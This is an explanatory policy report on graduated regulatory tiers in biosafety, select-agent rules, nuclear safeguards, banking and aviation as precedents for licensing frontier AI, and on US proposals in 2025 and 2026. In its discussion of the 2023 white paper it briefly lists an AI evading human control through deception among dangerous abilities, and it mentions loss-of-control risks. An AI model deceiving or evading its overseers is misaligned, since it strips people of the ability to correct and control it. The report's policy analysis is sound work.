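# Graduated regulatory tiers in biosafety, nuclear safeguards, banking and aviation as precedents for licensing frontier AI

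## What is a tiered regulatory regime, and who proposes one for frontier AI?

Under a tiered regulatory regime, regulators sort materials, firms or products into classes and impose heavier duties on each class than on the one below. Governments have run such regimes for decades in microbiology, nuclear energy and aviation, and introduced them for the largest banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Researchers and campaigners now cite them as precedents for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some want to require developers to hold a licence, while others want graded safety standards without licensing. People often confuse the two proposals in public debate.

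### The basic terms

British driving licences have all the parts of a tiered regulatory regime. An ordinary car licence issued today covers vehicles of up to 3,500 kg. Driving a lorry of up to 7,500 kg requires a further category, with a medical report and more tests, and heavier lorries require another. Each category is a **tier**, a class of regulated things or firms with heavier obligations than the class below. The vehicle's weight is the **boundary variable**, the quantity or property that decides the tier. 3,500 kg is a **threshold**, the value at which one tier ends and the next begins. A **licence** is official permission without which an activity is unlawful; the authority grants it on conditions and can withdraw it.

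**Recalibration** means changing a threshold, or the variable it applies to, because technology or markets have changed. Britain, for example, raised the weight limit for driving on a car licence from 3,500 kg to 4,250 kg for zero-emission vehicles, because a heavy battery can push an electric van over the old limit with the same load that a diesel van carries under it.

A driver can check the weight on the vehicle's plate against the limit in the rules, and companies dealing in more sensitive technologies have been able to make similar checks. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that US export-control rules have for decades publicly listed encryption bit lengths and performance figures for computing hardware, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified. Companies could therefore work out their obligations without learning how officials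 judged the danger.

### What a tier can classify

Some regimes classify a material. The US rules on select agents (pathogens and toxins whose possession requires federal registration) do this, as do the rules that sort plutonium and enriched uranium by quantity. Bank supervisors classify institutions. They score the largest international banks (global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs) and put each in a bucket with a fixed additional capital requirement. Aviation authorities classify a product when they sort small aeroplanes by number of passenger seats. They also classify the consequence of a failure, and demand far more evidence about a function whose loss could bring the aircraft down than about one whose loss would only inconvenience the crew. Biosafety levels, the four sets of practices, equipment and building features for laboratory work with biological agents, depend on both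 the agent and what the scientists do with it.

What a regime classifies determines how a regulated party can move between tiers. A kilogram of plutonium is classified the same way whoever holds it. A bank can move to a lower bucket by shedding business, and an aircraft designer can add an independent backup so that a single fault does less harm.

| Regime | Boundary variable | Number of tiers | Who assigns the tier | Legal force |
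|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels (US) | Danger of the agent and of the procedures | 4 | The laboratory's own institution, after a risk assessment that follows federal guidance | Soft standard; a funding condition for some federally supported research |
| Select agents (US) | Presence on a federal list | 2: select agents, and the Tier 1 subset | The health and agriculture departments, by regulation | Licence, in the form of federal registration |
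| Nuclear material (US, civil) | Type, enrichment and quantity of material | 3 | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, applied to what the holder possesses | Licence |
| Nuclear facilities (US Department of Energy) | Reach of the harm that a release could do | 3 | The contractor that runs the facility, subject to the department's approval | Binding on contractors, who need an approved safety analysis |
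| G-SIB buckets | Score built from size, complexity, cross-border activity and other indicators | 5 | The Financial Stability Board, yearly, with the Basel Committee and national authorities | Soft international standard that national rules make binding |
| Small aeroplanes (US) | Maximum passenger seats | 4, with separate rules for airliners | The Federal Aviation Administration's rules, applied to the design | Licence, in the form of a type certificate |
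| Design assurance levels (aviation) | Severity of the failure to which a function could contribute | 5, from A to E | The manufacturer, through a safety assessment that the regulator reviews | Soft standard that regulators accept as a route to the certificate |

In several of these rows, the tier is separate from the licence. A large bank has its banking licence long before anyone calculates its score, and its bucket only adds to the capital it must hold. A biosafety level is primarily advice, not a licence.

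### Frontier AI, training compute and model weights

Developers make a modern AI model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, which software corrects repeatedly until the model predicts the data well. **Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. The final numbers are the **model weights**, and anyone who obtains them can copy them and run the model with ordinary software and hardware. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, but it is much harder to predict what the finished model will be able to do.

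For that reason, several developers use another kind of line, the **capability threshold**, which is a defined ability at which stronger safeguards become due. The developer tests its model to see whether it has reached the threshold. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most of them describe such thresholds. So far, the companies have largely set these thresholds themselves.

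### Licensing as an option in the 2023 white paper

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early discussion of licensing. The white paper had two dozen contributors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. It defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Examples of such abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. The definition excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones, on the ground that more targeted rules suit them better.

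The word "could" matters because many of the safeguards they propose apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They suggest training compute as an initial way to identify these models, but concede that better data and algorithms can produce the same performance without as much compute. They also concede that their definition is not yet precise enough for a regulator to use.

Anderljung and colleagues argue for regulation because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly. They propose a process for setting standards, registration and reporting duties that let a regulator see what developers are doing, and some means of enforcing compliance. Enforcement could come through licensing or through a supervisory authority with the power to identify and punish breaches. The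 choice matters because such a supervisor acts after a developer has fallen short, whereas a licensing body can refuse permission beforehand. Airlines, nuclear power stations, drug manufacturers and banks already operate under licences. Anderljung and colleagues do not choose between the two options. The licence they describe would cover the deployment of frontier models and "potentially" their development, and they warn against overregulation as well as delay.

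Their scheme has two categories, frontier models and all others. The response to frontier models is graded by assessed risk, so a developer might release a model without restriction, release it with safeguards, or withhold it.

### Risk tiers from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes a full set of tiers. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compares the tiers to the five US classes of controlled drugs and to the AI Safety Levels of the developer Anthropic. An AI system's tier depends on how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

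- **RT0**, strong in none of them: no duties.
- **RT1**, strong in one: national authorities audit the system's safety before deployment.
- **RT2**, strong in two: the developer registers the training with its national authority and, before deployment, obtains approval of an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level.
- **RT3**, strong in all three: the authority approves a safety and security plan before training begins. Deployment requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification and remains controllable.
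- **RT4**, more than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use: prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap.

Officials would have to judge RT0 to RT3 from descriptions and examples, but could determine RT4 by counting. The examples date quickly. In February 2025 the institute put OpenAI's o3 model in RT2, as general and intelligent but not strongly autonomous. By December 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), frontier models were working through complex, multi-step problems on their own at expert level. Such models would probably count as strong in all three properties. RT3 would effectively be a ban for now, because no developer can supply the proof it requires for a large neural network. The institute replies that AI may soon be able to write code that humans can formally verify.

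The institute cites nuclear power to justify numerical risk limits in RT2. It says a US plant may run only if experts approve a study that puts the annual risk of meltdown below one in a million. This overstates the precedent, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's usual benchmark for damage to a reactor core is about one in ten thousand per reactor-year, and regulators use it more as a guide to judgement than as a condition of every licence.

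### The hazard-level framework of November 2026

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which circulated in Washington in November 2026, draws most directly on the older regimes. Its text names no author or issuing body. Its central complaint is that nuclear facilities have hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, while AI has no common scale and a few developers write their own.

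Under the framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set AI hazard levels and the safeguards required at each. They would model the levels on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

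The framework would place federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, to review safeguards during development. This arrangement is modeled on the oversight of major financial institutions and nuclear power plants. The examiners' remit would be limited to national security and would exclude content moderation and business decisions. A further part concerns military and intelligence uses of AI. It calls for independent testing before deployment, and for civil liability where a company knowingly conceals serious risks.

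The framework includes no general licence and doesn't specify how many levels there would be, what variable would separate them, or whether a model would get one level overall or one for each danger. One of its two precedents, the Energy Department's categories, binds the contractors that run the department's facilities. The other, biosafety levels, is guidance, so a private laboratory that takes no federal money and holds no select agents largely chooses its own precautions. The framework claims that America does not let companies decide for themselves how to handle deadly pathogens. That is true of select agents but only partly true of the biosafety levels the framework proposes to copy.

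### Where US policy stands

No federal rule in the United States requires a licence to build or release a frontier model. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before wider release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September is also voluntary. The White House finished its testing framework by early August but kept it confidential, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

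Officials have nevertheless held models back. De Mooy reports a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, at a time when there were no published criteria or defined timelines. For the companies affected, this came close to a licence requirement, but they could not see what threshold triggered it.

The proposals in Congress differ mainly in who could refuse permission, and to whom. The 2023 framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had five pillars, the first of which was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would have the National Security Agency review covered models before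 release. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model. But if the government missed its deadline of 30 days, with a possible 30 more, they could go ahead, whereas a licence applicant normally has to wait for a decision.

The FRONTIER Act classifies institutions. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), large frontier developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models used internally, and very large developers would also have to retain an outside verifier licensed by the government. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, would start with binding federal standards enforced by government examiners, and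 add accredited private verifiers only once there is a market of verifiers that can resist capture by the companies they check.

Part of the industry has moved in the same direction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the outline would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, and would let the government block models that testers find unsafe. Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* is more sceptical. It notes that air travel took decades of regulation and science to become safe, and argues that there is little prospect of certifying any AI model as safe, because safety testing depends on knowledge gained from past mistakes.

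### What to ask of a precedent

Whether any of the older regimes can bear the weight that these proposals put on it depends on details that the word "tier" hides. Four questions bring them out:

- **How did the regulators draw the line?** A threshold may come from physics, from accident records, from expert judgement or from a negotiation.
- **What rises with the tier?** It may be physical barriers, capital, paperwork, inspection or the burden of proof.
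- **How does the line move?** Some regimes have a fixed schedule for recalibration, and others wait for an accident or a change in the law.
- **Would it work for AI?** That requires a boundary variable that someone can measure before the harm is done, and safeguards that reduce the danger at each level.

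## How were the four biosafety levels set, and what does each one add?

The four US biosafety levels run from BSL-1, which suits a school laboratory, to BSL-4, where staff wear pressurised suits or work through gas-tight cabinets. Federal scientists developed the levels between 1969 and 1984, using surveys of laboratory staff who had caught the diseases they studied, and expert judgement where no such record existed.

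### The infections behind the levels

Microbiologists were tracking laboratory infections long before biosafety levels existed. Sulkin and Pike sent a questionnaire to 5,000 laboratories and in 1951 reported 1,342 infections, about 3% of them fatal. Only a third of the infections had appeared in the literature. By 1976, Pike's cumulative count was 3,921. These figures come from the National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989), which reprints an early edition of the US biosafety manual.

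Fewer than one in five of the infections followed a known accident. In the others, the person had only worked with the organism. The most plausible explanation, though unconfirmed, was that they had inhaled aerosols, the fine airborne droplets released by blending, shaking or centrifuging a culture. Much of the difference between one biosafety level and the next concerns aerosols.

There was much less evidence of danger to the public. The Center for Disease Control (CDC, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention) recorded 109 laboratory infections between 1947 and 1973, and no spread to relatives or other contacts. Smallpox was an exception, with three secondary cases from two laboratory outbreaks in England in 1973 and 1978.

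### From classes of organism to classes of laboratory

In 1969 the CDC issued a booklet, *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*, which sorted disease-causing organisms into classes. Laboratories used the booklet, in its fourth edition by 1974, as a general reference, but no single publication yet described in detail the techniques and equipment needed for each kind of work.

Genetic engineering prompted the next step. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different species, because nobody knew whether the resulting organisms would be dangerous. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They agreed that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment, and outlined four grades from minimal to high. They also wanted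 researchers to use weakened host bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and to postpone the most dangerous experiments. They had far less evidence for their risk estimates than CDC had for its classes, since no one had yet fallen ill from a recombinant organism.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar grades into rules for its grant holders in June 1976. The NIH Guidelines had four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. NIH borrowed most of the content. *Appendix G* of the Guidelines, which describes the levels, attributes them to existing methods of containing pathogens. It adds that the National Cancer Institute had three levels for tumour viruses, which roughly match P2 to P4. From 1978 NIH relaxed many of the requirements for recombinant work, as the feared hazards did not appear.

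NIH's *Laboratory Safety Monograph* (1979) expanded the 1976 technical appendix. One contributor, John Richardson, ran CDC's biosafety office and then co-edited the first edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), which CDC and NIH published in 1984. Its four biosafety levels paralleled P1 to P4 and were consistent with CDC's four classes of organism. Three labels for the levels still appear. According to *Biosafety*, a chapter in a US Army medical textbook, "P" is historical, the NIH Guidelines use "BL" and the BMBL uses "BSL".

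Committees of experts defined the biosafety levels in words, without numerical thresholds between them, and decided which organisms fit each level. BSL-2 is for organisms of "moderate" hazard, and BSL-3 is for those with a real potential to infect through the air and cause serious or fatal disease.

### Risk groups and biosafety levels

CDC's classes became today's **risk groups**. A risk group describes an organism, while a biosafety level describes the conditions in which someone works with it. Organisms in Risk Group 1 do not cause disease in healthy adults; FSU's *Risk Groups and Associated Agents from the NIH Guidelines* gives the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* as an example. Those in Risk Group 2 cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Those in Risk Groups 3 and 4 cause serious or lethal disease, but treatment or prevention may exist for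 Group 3 and usually does not for Group 4.

St. Olaf's *Risk Groups*, a college safety page, cautions that biosafety levels correlate with risk groups but "do not equate" to them. People tend to use the two numbers interchangeably because they often match. According to *Biological Risk Assessment*, a BMBL chapter, the risk assessment that connects the two considers the organism's hazards, the activities that could expose someone to it, the likelihood that exposure would cause infection, and the probable consequences.

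The route of infection can matter more than severity. Hepatitis B can kill, but laboratory staff catch it mainly through needle injuries and splashes, so it belongs at BSL-2. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis travels through the air and belongs at BSL-3. An effective vaccine can loosen the requirements. In the early manual, vaccinated staff in a BSL-4 building could work on Rift Valley fever virus without pressurised suits if they had decontaminated the facility and nobody was handling another BSL-4 organism there. The procedure also matters, because growing a large volume of a microbe or spinning it in a centrifuge creates more opportunity for infection than examining a small sample.

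### What BSL-2, BSL-3 and BSL-4 add

The table follows the edition that the National Research Council reprinted. Later editions changed details but kept the structure. A biological safety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that keeps aerosols away from the worker, and an autoclave sterilises with pressurised steam.

| Level | Typical organisms | Added practices | Added equipment | Added building features |
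|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | *Bacillus subtilis* | Hand-washing, daily cleaning of surfaces, no food and no mouth pipetting | None | Sink, surfaces that are easy to clean |
| BSL-2 | Hepatitis B virus, salmonella | Training with pathogens, limited access, a biosafety manual, medical follow-up after exposure | Safety cabinets for procedures likely to create aerosols | Autoclave |
| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacterium, *Coxiella burnetii* (Q fever) | No open work on the bench, strictly controlled access, decontamination of clothing before laundering | Cabinets or equivalent protection for all work that could create infectious aerosols | Two sets of doors, sealed windows, ventilation that draws air inwards |
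| BSL-4 | Lassa fever virus | Full change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, a log of everyone who enters | Gas-tight cabinets, or pressurised suits with their own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone, airlocks, decontamination of exhaust air |

A BSL-2 laboratory can fit into an ordinary room. A BSL-3 laboratory is much harder to add to an existing building, mainly because of the ventilation. CDC and NIH recognised that many laboratories lacked BSL-3 building features, so they allowed routine work with BSL-3 organisms in a BSL-2 facility if staff rigorously followed BSL-3 practices and used BSL-3 equipment. Only the laboratory's own director could approve this.

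The upper levels also better protect people outside. In the early manual, air from a BSL-3 room could go outdoors unfiltered if it was dispersed away from occupied areas, but air from a BSL-4 room had to be treated first.

### Tuberculosis at two levels

Suppose a hospital laboratory receives sputum from a patient with a cough. The sample could contain any of several organisms, and the request may not mention tuberculosis. Staff can safely do the first processing at BSL-2, but they should use a safety cabinet if the request or other information suggests an organism that spreads readily by aerosol.

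If staff then grow the tuberculosis bacterium, they produce far more of it, at a higher concentration, and an error could release it into the air, so research with such cultures belongs at BSL-3. Testing a culture against a standard set of drugs is repetitive enough to qualify for the director's exception, so a laboratory may do it in a BSL-2 room under BSL-3 practices.

The bacterium belongs to Risk Group 3 throughout, so an inspector who knew only which organisms a building held could not work out the right biosafety level.

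### Why the levels are mostly guidance

CDC and NIH publish *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* as guidelines. The NIH Guidelines are more binding, because institutions accept them as a condition of their grants. In 1977, Congress considered bills that would have extended the NIH recombinant DNA rules to private industry, but passed none.

An institution under the NIH Guidelines must have an institutional biosafety committee to review the research, and must report serious accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days. The biosafety level determines which accidents need an immediate report, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. At BSL-2, a spill or accident must be reported immediately if it has clearly exposed someone. At BSL-3 and BSL-4, a potential exposure is enough.

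NIH can suspend or end funding when an institution breaks the rules, but it cannot close a laboratory. The current Guidelines cover only recombinant and synthetic genetic material, so they do not apply to work with an unmodified natural pathogen, even at a university with NIH money. Other laws fill part of the gap, including workplace safety rules and federal registration for select agents. According to NIH's *APHL summary* (2026), public health laboratories described these laws to NIH as "interlocking regulations".

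Canada requires laboratories to hold a federal licence for most work with human pathogens and to report exposures to a national system. The licences give officials a list of the laboratories they are responsible for and a denominator for calculating accident rates.

### What the accident records show

Canadian laboratories reported 40 confirmed exposure incidents in 2022, or 3.8 for every 100 active licences (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*). Two led to suspected infections. The rate per licence is a rough measure, because one licence may cover a handful of staff and another a large institute. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, examined nine incidents that caused infections. Six involved Salmonella or *E. coli*, common bacteria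 that rarely require high containment. Most of the people affected were well educated and had years of experience.

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of published cases worldwide that found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, involving 51 pathogens. Eight were fatal, and procedural errors accounted for 69.3%. Three-quarters of the escapes from laboratories involved a Risk Group 3 pathogen. The incidents include six SARS infections soon after the 2003 epidemic: four from a single BSL-3 laboratory in China, one from a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore and one from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan.

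Recorded outcomes for select agents in the US were milder. Laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else.

All of these counts miss cases. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reviews the earlier catalogues and finds none of them complete, partly because the reports depend on laboratories disclosing their own accidents. The choice of cases can also skew the recorded causes. For a count covering 2011 to 2020, *Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development* excluded surveys that could not match an infection to its route and cause. This makes the data cleaner but could discard infections with no known accident, which made up more than 80% of Pike's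 total. None of these studies compares the same work at two biosafety levels, so they cannot show how many infections each step up in level prevents.

Oversight of BSL-4 laboratories varies by country. There were 38 such laboratories in 2010 and 2011, including 10 in the United States and 14 in Europe. In 2021 Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University counted 59 in 23 countries, including some that were planned or under construction. Only about a quarter of those countries scored highly for biosafety and biosecurity on the Global Health Security Index. The scores are based on public documents that show whether a country has laws, a responsible agency and training requirements. They don't measure what happens inside laboratories, so a country with good rules but poor enforcement could score well.

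### The WHO drops fixed levels

Potts writes in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* that CDC and NIH revise the BMBL "as needed", with no ongoing review between editions. Work on the sixth edition began in mid-2015. It came out in 2020, eleven years after the fifth, and kept the four levels.

The World Health Organization (WHO) took a different course in the same year. The fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* stopped using four fixed levels to organise its advice. Staff first rate how likely an exposure or release is and how severe the consequences would be, then combine the two ratings in a grid. The result leads to one of three sets of measures:

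- **Core requirements** apply to every laboratory and include good technique, training, protective clothing and safe disposal of waste. The WHO expects them to suffice for most diagnostic work.
- **Heightened control measures** address particular risks. A laboratory might add a safety cabinet for one procedure and respirators for another, without rebuilding the room.
- **Maximum containment measures** resemble BSL-4 and apply to the most dangerous work.

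The WHO mainly argued that people had come to equate risk groups with biosafety levels. A country might assume that every Risk Group 3 organism needed a full BSL-3 building, whatever the procedure. Such buildings are costly to run, and a poor country that builds one may be unable to maintain its ventilation. If most accidents come from procedural errors, as the published cases suggest, training may prevent more infections than extra engineering would.

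The objections to the change are mainly practical. A good risk assessment needs expertise, which is scarcest in the countries the change is supposed to help. Two laboratories can also assess the same work differently, and one with a deadline or a tight budget has a reason to prefer the lower rating. A funder, an inspector or a visiting scientist knows roughly what to expect from the label "BSL-3" but learns much less from "heightened control measures". Many national rules still refer to levels, so laboratories often have to use both systems.

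### US reform in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's May 2025 executive order on biological research addressed a narrower danger, "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could make an organism more harmful, for instance by helping it spread or resist treatment. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the existing policy, but the replacement took more than fourteen months.

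The new policy, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for such research. It also moves from a system based mainly on lists of pathogens to one based on what an experiment might produce, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must now check all their life sciences research against the criteria. Those that violate the policy can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years. Research that NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous remains paused until the agency sets its own requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

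Supporters argue that no list can anticipate every dangerous experiment, and Wain-Hobson praises the policy for that reason in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support. The WHO's reform involves a similar trade-off, since assessing risk case by case covers more situations than a fixed category does but leaves laboratories less certain what is required of them.

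NIH began a wider review of biosafety in September 2025 and released a draft policy on 19 August 2026. The draft would replace the NIH Guidelines and cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as modified organisms. Under NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would apply to all such research at any institution with NIH funding, including projects funded by other sources.

Oversight would become lighter for low-risk work and remain strict at the top. A table of changes from NIH (2026) sets out the main differences:

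| Subject | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | The institution registers its biosafety committee and updates NIH yearly | NIH approves a written assurance, valid for four years |
| Lowering containment | NIH must approve every case | NIH approves first requests for Risk Groups 3 and 4; the local committee decides for Group 2 |
| Low-risk research | The full committee reviews it | One or more members may approve certain classes of experiment |
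| Accidents at BSL-3 and BSL-4 | Immediate report of any actual or potential exposure | Report of any incident |
| Accidents at BSL-2 | Immediate report of a clear exposure | Report if someone needs treatment specific to the organism, or if an infection, a release that threatens the community or a rule violation is involved |
| Public access | Freedom of information requests | The institution posts all incident reports online |

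The assurance would be the closest thing to a licence in the system, because an institution would need NIH's approval in advance and would have to renew it, but it would still be only a condition of funding.

Some of these changes reflect what NIH heard from laboratories. Members of the American Society for Microbiology raised the idea of letting institutions lower containment themselves in some circumstances, according to NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026). At another meeting, described in NIH's *NESBR Summary* (2026), participants pointed out that Risk Group 2 covers such a wide range of pathogens that reviewing all of them could overload committees, and scientists disagreed about whether transmissibility should affect an organism's risk group. NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026) records warnings that smaller institutions would struggle with the wider scope.

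NIH has also asked for views on whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, especially for genetically modified organisms, or whether oversight should use biosafety levels instead. This reopens a question that goes back to 1984. Comments closed on 19 October. NIH (2026) had planned to publish the final policy in the autumn, but had not announced one by the end of November. The new rules would take effect six months after publication.

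Neither reform applies to laboratories that receive no federal money. The July policy states that "additional statutory action is required" to stop dangerous gain-of-function research at all US entities, as Jones Day (2026) notes. A federal working group is to explore further laws and regulations, including for privately funded work.

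## What changes when a pathogen becomes a Tier 1 select agent?

Any laboratory that holds a select agent must register with the federal government, whoever funds its research. When the government moves an agent to Tier 1, the laboratory must also assess the trustworthiness of everyone with access, keep monitoring them, and put more barriers and alarms around the agent. The biosafety level can stay the same, because the Tier 1 requirements are mainly meant to prevent theft and deliberate misuse.

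### From shipping rules to registration

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker with ties to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by post from a culture collection. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order. The next year Congress passed a law under which CDC listed dangerous agents and registered the laboratories that shipped or received them. Laboratories that only stored an agent did not have to register, so when letters containing anthrax killed five people in autumn 2001, the government had no complete list of who held the bacterium.

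The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, from possessing select agents. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 extended registration to possession and use. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported an estimate that the resulting rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 to implement. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture have enforced the rules since 2003 through the Federal Select Agent Program.

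### How the government chose the Tier 1 agents

In February 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He had died in 2008, before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider with years of approved access, and a criminal-records check is unlikely to catch someone like that.

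President Obama created Tier 1 in July 2010 through Executive Order 13546. The order partly responded to complaints from laboratories, and its text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, cites concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research. Reserving the strictest security for a few agents would allow lighter rules for the rest. According to Occupational Health & Safety (2011), an expert panel scored all 82 agents then on the list against 20 criteria and identified those that could cause mass casualties or comparable damage. Rules issued in October 2012 put the tier into effect.

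The formal test for Tier 1 is the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, combined with the most significant potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Fifteen of the 63 entries on the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* now meet it:

- **Bacteria:** those that cause anthrax, plague, tularemia, glanders and melioidosis; a close relative of the anthrax bacterium; and the *Clostridium* species that make botulinum toxin.
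- **Viruses:** Ebola, Marburg, Nipah, the two smallpox viruses, foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest (cattle plague).
- **Toxins:** botulinum neurotoxins.

Foot-and-mouth disease virus, which is in Tier 1, hardly affects people, but an outbreak could ruin livestock farming. Lassa fever virus needs BSL-4 containment but is not in Tier 1. Of the 119 institutions registered for Tier 1 agents in 2024, 48 had approval to work in BSL-2 laboratories.

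### What every laboratory must do, and what Tier 1 adds

To register, an institution lists its agents, its rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which the institution must usually renew at least every three years. The FBI checks the records of each person on the list. In 2024 it identified 18 people whom the law bars from access, seven because they were in the country unlawfully and six because of a serious conviction. Four appealed unsuccessfully.

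Once registered, the institution must keep an inventory, obtain approval before any transfer, and immediately report a theft, loss or release. Some experiments, such as making an agent resistant to a drug used against it, need separate permission.

The regulations on security and biosafety (42 CFR 73.11 and 73.12) set out the extra duties for Tier 1:

| Subject | Every select agent | Added for Tier 1 |
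|---|---|---|
| Staff | FBI records check, valid for three years | The employer assesses suitability before access and monitors it afterwards; staff report concerns about themselves and colleagues |
| Barriers | Security plan based on a risk assessment of the site | At least three successive barriers, one of them monitored for breaches, and an intrusion alarm whenever the area is empty |
| Response | Written incident response plan | Guards or police arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers hold an intruder until they do |
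| Access | Approved people only, or visitors under escort | Specific approval for work outside normal hours; entry procedures for visitors and their vehicles |
| Health | Biosafety plan | An occupational health programme that everyone with access must join |

The suitability assessment is the largest change. The FBI checks a name against fixed legal grounds for refusal, but the employer has to judge whether the person is suitable, perhaps from references, past employment and interviews. The regulations set no pass mark, so two universities could reach different decisions about the same scientist. Colleagues may also hesitate to report a friend's drinking or erratic behaviour.

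Moving an agent into Tier 1 changes little for a laboratory that already holds another Tier 1 agent. Nipah virus became a Tier 1 agent in January 2025. Laboratories grow it at BSL-4, and all eight US institutions with BSL-4 approval were already registered for Tier 1 agents. They had the required barriers and alarms, but staff who had worked only with Nipah would have needed a suitability assessment.

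### Toxin limits and weakened strains

A laboratory can hold a small amount of a listed toxin without registering. The limit applies to each principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project. A 2008 safety sheet from UCCS, a Colorado university, lists most of the older figures below. The government raised nearly all of the limits in 2017 and the conotoxin limit in 2025.

| Toxin | Limit in 2008 (mg) | Current limit (mg) |
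|---|---|---|
| Botulinum neurotoxins | 0.5 | 1 |
| Staphylococcal enterotoxins | 5 | 100 |
| Conotoxins | 100 | 200 |
| Saxitoxin, tetrodotoxin | 100 | 500 |
| Abrin, ricin | 100 | 1,000 |
| Diacetoxyscirpenol, T-2 toxin | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Requirements rise most sharply for botulinum toxin. An investigator can hold 0.9 mg without registering but must meet all the Tier 1 requirements to hold 1.1 mg. Because the limit applies to each investigator separately, ten investigators in one building could each hold 900 mg of ricin, 9 grams in total, without registering. Bacteria and viruses have no minimum quantity, since a laboratory can grow a large stock from a few cells or particles.

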